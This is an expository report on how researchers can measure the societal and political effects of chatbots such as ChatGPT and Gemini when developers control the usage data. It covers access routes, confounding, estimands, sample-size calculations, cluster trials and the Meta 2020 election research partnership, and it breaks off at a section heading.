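# Measuring the societal effects of deployed AI systems when the developer controls the data

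## What the developer holds and what an outside study needs

Researchers who study the societal effects of AI systems examine how chatbots and similar products affect their users' opinions, wellbeing, work and politics. The developer, the company that runs the system, holds most of the evidence. This includes the usage data, which are records of what users did and what the system answered, including conversations, settings and times. The developer also decides which outsiders may see these records, and it can change the system while outsiders are studying it.

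OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two totals can't meaningfully be added, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and an unknown number of people use both products.

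Some of those people are voters, and the running example will be whether a chatbot that many voters use changes their political views. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who asked AI to research their ballot and even to decide whom to vote for. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

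To answer the question, a researcher has to know who used the chatbot, how much they used it, and what it said to them. The researcher also has to compare voters who got the chatbot (or one version of it) with voters who did not, and the voters' own politics must not have affected who got what. Someone then has to find out what both groups believed and how they voted afterwards.

### Who holds which record

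The developer holds nearly all the data on how people use its own product. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, reviewed the privacy policies of five leading chatbots and found that all five companies monitored how people used them. Usage records can include the text of a conversation, the time, the version of the system that answered, any refusals, and whether the user flagged an answer or asked for a new one.

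These details matter because two voters who ask the same question on the same day can get answers from different models and may not know it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, lacked such details. It used transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, which contained the conversations but not the configurations that users or the companies had set up. Character.AI users create their own characters, so for that service the audit could only report averages across whatever characters people had made.

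The developer also has the records of its own experiments. Software companies routinely give a new version of a product to a random share of users and compare them with the rest. If a company has tested two models that differ in how they discuss politics, it may already have at least part of the comparison needed for the voter question.

The company mostly lacks data on outcomes. OpenAI does not know how a ChatGPT user voted, and because the ballot is secret, a researcher can learn it only by asking. Political attitudes, health and loneliness appear in the logs only when a user happens to mention them, so the logs are not a reliable measure of them. Even the purpose of a conversation can be unclear. Nicholas gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an unpaid payment, which could be a phishing scam or an awkward note to an associate.

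The developer also cannot see what its users do on rival products, and people do move between them. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Suppose OpenAI withheld political answers from a random group of users, and many of them asked Gemini instead. In OpenAI's logs, those users would appear to have stopped asking about the election, when the experiment was really comparing ChatGPT's answers with Gemini's for them.

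The developer holds the records of use, but the data on users' lives is held elsewhere, so somebody has to link the two for each person. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that campaigns on the harms of digital products, has been asking researchers what data they are missing. The researchers find usage statistics insufficient. They want transcripts that follow one anonymised user across many sessions, and a way to relate those transcripts to measures such as demographics, health scores or loneliness.

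### Why usage figures are not effects

There are now many published figures on chatbot use. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 13% used chatbots to get news and one in ten used them for emotional support. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of it was practical, with people wanting information or help with a draft or an official document far more often than they wanted to state an opinion.

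This corrects a picture of chatbots as places for political argument, but it doesn't address the voter question. Zu points out that the collections are not probability samples of AI users or voters, and the analysis covers what users typed but not what the chatbots replied. In the study's one causal comparison, political messages from US users became more opinionated and more emotional after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, while messages from elsewhere did not. That is an effect of an election on what people say to chatbots, and nobody can use the same logs to measure how chatbots affect people.

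Comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate a chatbot's effect if something else influences both who uses it and how they fare. This problem is called confounding, and loneliness could cause it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others start using a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Of the 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. A survey would find a gap of more than 40 percentage points, due entirely to who chose to use the chatbot.

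If the chatbot cured one in five of its lonely users of their loneliness, 80 of the 180 users would still be lonely. That is 44%, compared with 12% of non-users, so a helpful product would look harmful. More data would not help, because even a billion records would only estimate the same misleading gap more precisely.

The same problem arises in the political case. Voters who turn to a chatbot in October may be the undecided ones, whose views would have shifted late in the campaign anyway. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or party, but not for those they haven't. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot solves this problem because lonely people and undecided voters end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, but only the developer can do that in the real product.

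### Four things the developer controls

An outside study depends first on what the developer records and how long it keeps the records. Nicholas found that retention periods differed between products and that many of the services let certain business customers opt out of having their data kept. If a company deletes its spring conversations in the summer, no one can study them after an autumn election, even with good legal or contractual arrangements.

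The company also decides who may see the records, unless a law overrides its decision. When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. In spring 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, let three outside groups study its usage data in aggregated form. A company that grants access can still limit it. Nicholas imagines a tool that would let users send researchers their own prompts without the system's replies, or only their last five conversations. Prompts without replies would be nearly useless for the voter question.

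The developer also controls how the system behaves during the study. Developers often change their products, usually for reasons unrelated to research. On 9 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, Google removed two of the three Gemini models from free accounts, and Rijo notes that its help pages gave no reason. A researcher who had surveyed free users in September and again in November would have been studying two different chatbots, possibly without realising it. This control also makes the developer a valuable partner, since no one else can give half of the real users a different version and keep it unchanged until voting ends.

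Finally, the developer has a large say in what the public reads. It can publish the usage figures that suit it and leave out the rest. Alphabet's results, for instance, gave the Gemini app's monthly users but no figure for daily use. Nicholas reports that Microsoft's 2024 transparency report consisted largely of marketing language and statistics without context. At the time, no other company that had signed up to government commitments on AI transparency had published one. A company can also ask for final approval of outside researchers' papers. The Center for Humane Technology worries that people who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results, though it cites no case where this happened.

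### How social media data closed

Researchers have lost this kind of access before. Social media platforms used to offer open APIs, interfaces that let researchers' programs request public posts in bulk. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public content on its platforms. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes the result as a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence about platforms and the access available to people who could produce it.

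User consent did not always protect a project either. Volunteers installed New York University's Ad Observer, a browser extension, to share the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook shut the project down, arguing that it broke the company's terms of service and a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that its order did not forbid the project and, as Nicholas recounts, reprimanded Facebook for using the order as a pretext.

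Chatbots are harder for outsiders to study than social media was. Posts on X are public, so journalists and researchers could still see what was circulating even after the interface closed. Only one person sees a chatbot conversation, so if a chatbot gives thousands of people the same bad advice, none of them can see that the others got it too.

### The case for restricting access and the case for opening it

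Companies have good reasons to be careful about sharing conversations with outside researchers. People ask chatbots for medical advice, use them as therapists and write sexual fiction with them, and employees paste in source code and confidential business data. Removing names does not solve this, because the text of a long conversation can identify its author. Shared data can also reach people it was not meant for, as happened at Facebook when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got hold of personal data that an academic's app had collected through one of the platform's interfaces. Even without a leak, users who suspect that strangers might read their conversations may stop asking for help they need.

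Developers also have reason to worry that competitors could train models on released conversations. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley trained a freely available model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, producing a passable competitor for about $300 in training costs. Some logs are also dangerous to release because they show how users got round a system's safeguards, and others could follow the same steps.

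Nicholas argues that policymakers are regulating without knowing which of the many possible harms are occurring. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and intuition is a poor guide to likelihood. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge in cheating, but early research found that high school students were cheating about as much as before. Usage data could also reveal harms and benefits that nobody has thought to look for. At present, some of these harms come to light only through lawsuits, which are a poor way to learn about them. The Center for Humane Technology points to the case of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, parts of which became public because his family sued. The group advised the family's lawyers, so it is not a neutral party, and one case cannot establish how often such things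 happen or what causes them.

Nicholas's other argument concerns trade-offs. In 2024, after tests found that chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions at all. Nicholas says it is impossible to judge that decision without knowing how many people used Gemini for this purpose, and how. That seems right, but one would also need to know whether those people then went to an election office's website, asked a worse chatbot, or didn't look any further. Even a complete set of Gemini's logs would not be enough to determine these effects.

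Privacy and security are strong reasons for developers not to hand over raw conversations, but much weaker reasons not to publish an average difference between two randomly chosen groups, which can be done without exposing anyone. The trade-secret argument also applies mainly to conversations in bulk. Companies also fear embarrassment, but in that case the public interest favors disclosure. Nicholas would let developers vet researchers and insist on safeguards, but not block findings because they hurt the brand.

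### Four access routes

Outside researchers have several main ways to get data, which leave the developer with different amounts of control. In a partnership, the company agrees to supply data or run an experiment with them, as Meta did with academics around the 2020 US election. Researchers can also have a legal right to demand data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a regulator request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. In data donation, users obtain their own records and give them to researchers, as 300 ChatGPT users did for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) by using their right of access under European privacy law.

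Researchers can also run their own experiments without the developer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports one in which researchers randomly assigned participants either to talk with a chatbot told to persuade them about immigration or the minimum wage, or to receive a placebo such as an unrelated video. But the conversations lasted at most 500 seconds and the chatbot was told to argue one side, which is rather different from how a voter might use ChatGPT throughout October to understand the ballot.

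## Stating the effect to be measured and how large a study must be

Before an experiment can settle whether chatbots change people's political views, researchers must specify which chatbot, which people, and what comparison they mean. They therefore start from an estimand, the exact effect a study sets out to measure. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, attributes much of the dispute over social media and teenagers' mental health to unstated estimands. Critics of the platforms were talking about the effects of years of mass adoption, while the experiments measured what happened when a few people stopped using social media for a few weeks.

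One estimand for the voter question would be the average effect of keeping ChatGPT through October, rather than going without it, on support for the Democratic House candidate among registered voters who used ChatGPT in September. Support would be measured on a scale from 0 to 100 on the day before the 2026 midterms. Changing any part of this definition may change the answer.

The control condition, meaning what the comparison group gets, is the part people most often leave vague. That group may get Gemini or a search engine rather than nothing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than a control group that left for only the first of those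 weeks. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) The 0.060 is therefore the effect of six weeks off compared with one, and the effect compared with no weeks off could be different.

### Having a chatbot, changing it, and everyone having it

The broadest question about an individual is how using a chatbot at all affects her. So many people already use one that researchers often have to study this by getting users to stop. Felton argues that stopping may not undo what starting did. A teenager who has learned to compare herself with others on social media may keep doing so through three weeks away. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of long-time users of the language app Duolingo who stop for a week. They would remain about as fluent as before, but it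 would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a voter who formed her opinion of the president over two years of conversations with ChatGPT won't lose it by giving up the chatbot in October.

A narrower question is what one version or feature does to people who have the chatbot anyway. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) calls the rules that govern a chatbot's replies, including its hidden instructions, training and settings, a "policy". The policy effect is the effect of deploying one policy rather than another. Developers' routine product tests are suited to measuring it. Developers can also avoid the Duolingo problem with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps off a new feature from the day it launches. But both groups still have a chatbot, so if two versions push voters to the left by the same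 amount, the measured effect is zero.

Measuring the effect of a kind of conversation, such as a rude or flattering one, is harder. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each get a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange gets worse. Their chatbots were randomly assigned, but their own behavior helped determine how rude the conversations were. A researcher who compares rude conversations with polite ones is therefore largely comparing trolls with therapists. The experiment does validly measure the effect of instructing a chatbot to be uncivil, though the researcher may have hoped to learn more than that.

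Developers' own figures often describe the system's replies and leave out what happened to users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. That is an improvement in ChatGPT's replies, but whether distressed users fared better afterwards is a different estimand. To estimate it, OpenAI would have needed a comparison group, for example by releasing the update to a random half of users first, though holding back a safety fix for long would be hard to justify.

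Finally, a study might measure the effect of a whole population having chatbots. People who worry about democracy usually mean this effect. It can differ from the effect on one user, so even flawless experiments on individuals may not measure it.

### Potential outcomes and partial compliance

The standard notation for all this gives each person two potential outcomes. For voter i, Y_i(1) is the support she would report if she kept the chatbot, and Y_i(0) is the support she would report if she went without. The effect on her is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Nobody can ever observe it, because she either keeps the chatbot or doesn't. What researchers can estimate is the average over all N people:

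Average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

Random assignment makes this possible because researchers can then use the answers of people who go without the chatbot to estimate how the others would have answered without it.

In practice some people ignore their assignment. Let Z be 1 for the group that is supposed to keep the chatbot and 0 for the group that is supposed to give it up. The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) compares the two groups as chance formed them, whatever people went on to do:

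ITT = average Y where Z = 1 − average Y where Z = 0

Suppose researchers pay a random half of a sample to give up ChatGPT for October. In the unpaid group 90% of people use it that month, and in the paid group 40% still do, so the assignment changed the behaviour of half the sample. Call that difference in use c, here 0.5. If average support for the Democrat is 51 in the unpaid group and 50 in the paid group, the intention-to-treat effect is 1 point. The effect on compliers, the people whose use depended on the payment, is

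Effect on compliers = ITT / c = 1 / 0.5 = 2 points

This division assumes that the payment affects political views only by changing whether people use the chatbot, and that nobody does the opposite of what the payment encourages. The first assumption is doubtful for chatbots. Someone who goes from two hours a day to ten minutes still counts as a user, and if cutting back changed her views, the estimate for people who stopped completely wrongly includes that change.

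Dropping everyone who didn't follow their assignment and comparing the rest brings confounding back, because the people who will give up ChatGPT for money are probably those who relied on it least. When nearly everyone follows their assignment, the two estimates differ little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found them very similar in an experiment where 85% of participants reported complying.

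### How many people a study needs

Chance also decides which people end up in which group, so even a perfect experiment would give a slightly different answer each time. The usual measure of a study's sensitivity is its minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that it would find with a stated probability, by convention 80%. For two equal groups of n people, and with the effect in standard deviations, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomised trials, reduces to

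MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for four in five studies to find a significant result.

The minimum detectable effect is 0.028 standard deviations with 20,000 people per arm and 0.079 with 2,500. Enrolling eight times as many people therefore reduces it by a factor of slightly less than three.

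The smallest effect that a study with 2,500 people per arm can reliably detect, 0.079 standard deviations, is larger than the effects Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook (0.060) and Instagram (0.041). Detecting the Facebook effect takes about 4,400 people per arm, and detecting the Instagram effect takes about 9,300. A study with 2,500 per arm would have had only slightly better than an even chance of finding the first and about a 30% chance of finding the second. J-PAL quotes an old rule of thumb that calls 0.2 a small effect, which takes only about 400 people per arm to detect, but relying on that rule here would be misleading. J-PAL also notes that the rule comes from laboratory experiments on undergraduates and that later researchers have found it unrealistic in some real-world settings.

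If voters split evenly between two candidates, one standard deviation of vote choice is 50 percentage points. The study with 20,000 people per arm could then detect a shift as small as 1.4 points, and the one with 2,500 a shift as small as 4 points, but many elections are closer than that. Researchers would need about 157,000 people per arm to detect a half-point shift.

Partial compliance increases the required sample because it shrinks the difference between the groups without reducing the noise. The minimum detectable effect on compliers is the figure above divided by the compliance rate, c, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/c². A study needs 1.4 times as many people at 85% compliance, four times as many at 50%, and nine times as many at one third. A study with 20,000 people per arm and 50% compliance is only as sensitive as one with 5,000 per arm and full compliance.

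For common outcomes, outside researchers can cheaply reduce the sample they need by asking participants the same questions before the experiment starts. If the earlier answers have a correlation of r with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the required sample to a fraction 1 − r² of its original size. Political attitudes are quite stable, so r can be high. With a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 36% as many people, or 20,000 per arm could detect an effect of 0.017 standard deviations instead of 0.028.

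### When one person's chatbot affects another person

So far each voter's outcome has depended only on her own chatbot use. Interference means that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, and then the notation needs a second entry for what everyone else does. Write Y_i(1, 1) for voter i's outcome if she and everyone else have chatbots, Y_i(0, 1) if everyone but her has one, and Y_i(0, 0) if nobody does. The effect of a whole population having chatbots then splits into two parts:

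Y_i(1, 1) − Y_i(0, 0) = [Y_i(1, 1) − Y_i(0, 1)] + [Y_i(0, 1) − Y_i(0, 0)]

An experiment on scattered individuals measures the first bracket, because the people around them behave as before. Felton calls this a local effect, and the sum of the two brackets a global effect. The second bracket is the effect of other people's chatbots on someone who has none. The experiment cannot detect this effect, because people in both groups have the same surroundings. If a chatbot moves its user 2 points towards a candidate, and friends who use it move her another point by talking to her, the experiment measures an effect of 2 points when the effect on the population is 3.

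Felton describes several ways this could happen with social media. Friends show posts to non-users, low mood spreads from one teenager to another, people who abstain miss out on social life, and news outlets change what they publish to suit the platforms. Chatbot conversations are private, so people probably share less of their content. But voters still repeat what a chatbot told them, and campaigns may start writing their websites for chatbots to read.

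The second bracket can be larger than the first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that let US users share that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. They conclude that experiments on individuals will generally underestimate social media's effects on society. That seems plausible for attitudes that spread from person to person, but they acknowledge that such experiments can also overestimate effects. For example, a chatbot that improves one applicant's cover letter may win her the job, but if every applicant has it, the number of jobs stays the same. An experiment on individuals would find a benefit that mostly came at other applicants' expense.

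The remedy is to randomise whole towns, schools or networks of friends, so that participants get the same treatment as the people around them. Felton suggests such cluster-randomised trials for studying widespread access to generative AI. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials, describes a trial of this kind on social media, now under way in Bradford, England. The plan is to randomise 30 to 36 school year groups with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. Half the year groups get an app that, for six weeks, limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it overnight. The others get an app that only records use. Each school has year groups with each app, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves pupils exposed to friends in other years who may have the other app.

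Randomising groups costs precision because people in the same town or school resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the factor by which the required sample grows, known as the design effect:

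Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per cluster. Suppose researchers randomise 40 towns and survey 1,000 people in each, which again makes 20,000 per arm, and ρ is only 0.01. The design effect is about 11, so the study is as informative as one that randomised about 1,800 individuals per arm, and its minimum detectable effect rises from 0.028 to 0.093. Surveying more people in the same towns could lower it to no less than 0.089. Spreading the same 40,000 people over 200 towns would lower it to 0.048.

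Partial compliance is a bigger problem in cluster trials because they aim to change a person's surroundings. Felton reports that in one recent cluster trial of social media deactivation, only about 33% of the people around the main participants complied, so the trial reduced social media use in those circles without eliminating it. The trial still gave suggestive evidence that large-scale interventions have bigger effects per person.

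### Rare harms

Some of the most serious worries about chatbots concern things that happen to a very small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised the first figure to 0.20%, then with 1.2 billion weekly users, 600,000 more people would have such conversations each week.

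For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the formula in Rutterford and colleagues, without the design effect, gives the number of people needed per arm:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

(Squaring 2.8 before rounding it gives 7.85.) With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0020, the study needs about 110,000 people per arm. About 165 people in one group and 220 in the other would show the signs, so the finding would depend on a difference of 55 people. If only half of the treated group used the new model, the study would need more than 400,000 people per arm.

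Only the developer, or a team working with it, can realistically run this experiment. An outside team would have to recruit 220,000 people, get usable data from all of them, and control which model they used. By comparison, the experiment on X's feed had 4,965 participants in its main sample. The developer would need about one in 5,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users. A smaller study, with 20,000 people per arm, could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose from 0.15% to about 0.28%.

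Outsiders can reduce the number of participants they need by changing whom they study or what they measure. If they recruited people at higher risk, among whom the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, about 11,000 per arm would be enough. They could also measure something more common that tends to precede the harm, such as scores on a depression questionnaire. Both approaches are worthwhile, but the first measures the effect only in the high-risk group, and the second depends on how well the substitute measure predicts the harm.

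Even the developer's huge samples don't help if the measure is poor. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. A new model might also make people more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts they already had. The rate in the logs would then rise, even though the model might be helping.

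### Reading a null result

When a study reports no significant effect, it helps to look at the confidence interval, which shows roughly which true effects are compatible with the data. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Suppose a study with 2,500 people per arm estimates an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Its interval runs from −0.025 to 0.085, so the true effect could be slightly negative, or larger than the effect of leaving Facebook. If a study with 20,000 per arm estimates exactly zero, its interval runs from −0.02 to 0.02. Both teams could truthfully report no significant effect, but the first would have learned very little. J-PAL's *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023) describes this as the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence.

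How narrow an interval must be depends on how much a small effect on the outcome would matter. Few people would worry about a change of 0.02 standard deviations in well-being, but the same change in vote choice is one percentage point, which can decide a close race. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report no detectable effects on turnout or candidates' popularity in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. A reader should check whether their intervals exclude shifts large enough to change an election. Researchers can help by stating, before they see the data, how large an effect would matter.

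The interval also covers only chance error in the effect that the study measured. It does not account for years of earlier use or the influence of friends outside the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that many of the null results on social media may be artefacts of such problems, and that no simple correction is possible afterwards. They are right that these results do not show that the platforms are harmless to society. But the same argument could be used to dismiss any null result, so someone who believes in a large effect still needs other evidence for it, for instance from cluster trials or from what happens when a country sets an age limit.

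An average effect can also be small because a few people are badly harmed while most are fine. Suppose a chatbot makes 1% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and everyone else better off by 0.02 standard deviations. The average effect is a gain of about 0.01 standard deviations, which a study with 20,000 people per arm would most likely fail to detect, even though a million people would be seriously worse off if the chatbot had 100 million users.

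If researchers can identify in advance who is at risk, such as people with a history of psychosis, this is fairly easy to solve. With 20,000 people per arm, a group that makes up one percent of the sample has 200 people per arm. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations in the group, and the harm in the example is more than three times as large. If researchers can't identify the group, they can compare how many people in each arm fall below a clinical threshold, but for severe outcomes this again requires samples as large as those in the previous section. Testing one subgroup after another until one shows an effect is no substitute, because at the 5% level about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance.

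The table lists the minimum a study needs for each kind of question. Assignment records are the developer's records of which version it randomly gave each user.

| Question | Least data needed | Least control needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people ask a chatbot about the election? | Logs | None |
| Do heavy users hold different views from light users? (A difference, which need not be an effect) | Logs linked to surveys | None |
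| Did a version that the developer has already tested at random change what users asked? | Logs and assignment records | None, if the test has already run |
| Did that version change users' views? | Assignment records linked to surveys | None, if the test has already run and researchers can still survey both groups |
| Would a new version or feature change users' views? | Assignment records linked to surveys | Power to randomise versions within the product |
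| What does a month without the chatbot do to its users? | Surveys, with some check on who really stopped | Power to randomise payments to stop, which outsiders have |
| What happens when a whole town or school has the chatbot? | Surveys of users and non-users in many clusters | Power to randomise access by cluster; schools can provide it for their own accounts |
| Does a new model raise a rare harm from 0.15% to 0.20%? | Logs or health records, with assignment records, for about 220,000 people | Power to randomise versions within the product |

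## Working in partnership: the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

Outside researchers who want to know whether a new version of a product changes its users' views need someone who can randomly assign users to versions. In autumn 2020 Meta did this for a group of academics studying how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' politics during a presidential election. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is unusually well documented, because Meta and the academics published many of their terms and let an outsider watch them work.

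### How the partnership worked

Meta had worked with academics before, on a project with a nonprofit called Social Science One. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* recounts that the project lost its biggest backers because Meta took so long to produce data, and that some of the data researchers did receive was faulty. In 2020 researchers inside Meta approached two professors who chaired committees at Social Science One, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics. When Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the project that August, it stressed that it had not selected them itself.

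The academics proposed the questions and the designs. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they had an explicit agreement that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text. Meta could read each paper before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block the paper. The teams also preregistered their studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the data. This made it hard for either side to omit an unwelcome outcome unnoticed or build a paper around a chance result.

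Meta paid for the recruitment, the surveys and the participants' fees. The academics took no money from Meta for their work, and they paid for research assistants and time off teaching with funds from foundations and universities. Many of the academics had other ties to the company. In the paper on people who left the platforms, nine academic authors disclosed a past or present financial relationship with Meta, such as a research grant, consulting fees or shares.

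NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned participants in up to six waves between September 2020 and February 2021. According to NORC's *2020 Election Research Project*, NORC also tracked some participants' use of other apps and websites, and collected public records of voting and campaign donations for people who agreed; Facebook never held the voter files.

Meta's staff handled the raw platform data and wrote the code that prepared it for analysis. The academics reviewed that code. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said the academics could watch over a shared screen while a colleague at Meta tried out an analysis. Academics who collaborate with social media companies often get raw data by becoming temporary employees. This group refused because they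 wanted no financial ties, so they never had individual users' raw data on their own computers.

Meta invited Wagner to observe the project as its rapporteur and report publicly on how the research went. He sat in on 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing, and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He could also read emails, drafts, the governing documents and the journals' reviews.

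Meta recruited users with survey invitations at the top of their feeds, and 309,243 enrolled, according to the 2020 Election Research Project's *Survey Questionnaires*. Participants knew that the researchers might change what they saw, but those in the feed and advertising experiments did not know how. The team adopted a stopping rule from clinical trials, under which it would end a treatment before the election if participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

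### Three experiments on the feed

The first results appeared in July 2023, in three papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Three of the four reported experiments in which Meta changed people's feeds for three months.

One experiment replaced Facebook's and Instagram's usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Mathew Ingram, a media journalist, gives the sample as more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. People found the chronological feed less absorbing. Participants with the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, so the change cut their time by about a fifth. (Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the drop as 73%, but that number compares the control group with average users.)

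The change also affected what people saw. Political content on Facebook rose by 15%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed, because Facebook's algorithm normally ranks such sources lower. Uncivil posts fell by 43%. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content rose less, and uncivil posts did not fall.

None of this detectably changed how much people knew about politics, how far apart they were on the issues, or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. Some lawmakers had proposed chronological feeds as a remedy for polarisation, so the experiment directly tested a real policy proposal. It is less informative about why the policy failed. A feed with more misinformation and less abuse might polarise people in one way and calm them in another, and the experiment could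 measure only the combined effect. Iyer also notes that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so part of the treatment was a change of platform.

The second experiment removed reshared posts, which critics blame for making inflammatory content go viral. Political news in participants' feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%. Participants also knew less about the news as a result, although this is less certain to hold for Facebook users in general. Andrew Guess of Princeton, one of the lead authors, explained that most of the political news in people's feeds arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares had no significant effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

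The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the theory that social media traps people in echo chambers. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers used Facebook's estimate of each user's political leaning and ranked everything from friends, groups and Pages on the user's own side lower in their feed. They reduced this content as much as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. The analysis covered 23,377 people.

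Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 posts a day) and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw (92 posts a day). Posts from the other side filled less than half of the gap, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning. The treatment group also saw slightly less uncivil content and less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. But its members were more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts that still reached them, which partly offset the treatment.

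Nyhan and colleagues named eight attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and ratings of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056. That would mean the treatment made people slightly more partisan, but the estimate was not statistically significant. The team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight attitudes, and found no significant effect in any of its 272 planned subgroup comparisons.

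This is strong evidence about the treatment's effects, but the treatment was weaker than it sounds. Political posts made up about 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds, or roughly 36 of the 267 posts a control-group participant saw each day. If slightly more than half of those 36 came from like-minded sources and the experiment removed a third of those like-minded posts, each person lost only six or seven political posts a day. Participants could also still watch cable news and talk to their families. Nyhan and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and add that it is hard to persuade people in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

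The minimum detectable effect on affective polarisation among the participants was 0.019 standard deviations. That is about half what the basic formula gives for two groups of this size, presumably in large part because the researchers adjusted for earlier answers.

### Leaving the platforms and removing the ads

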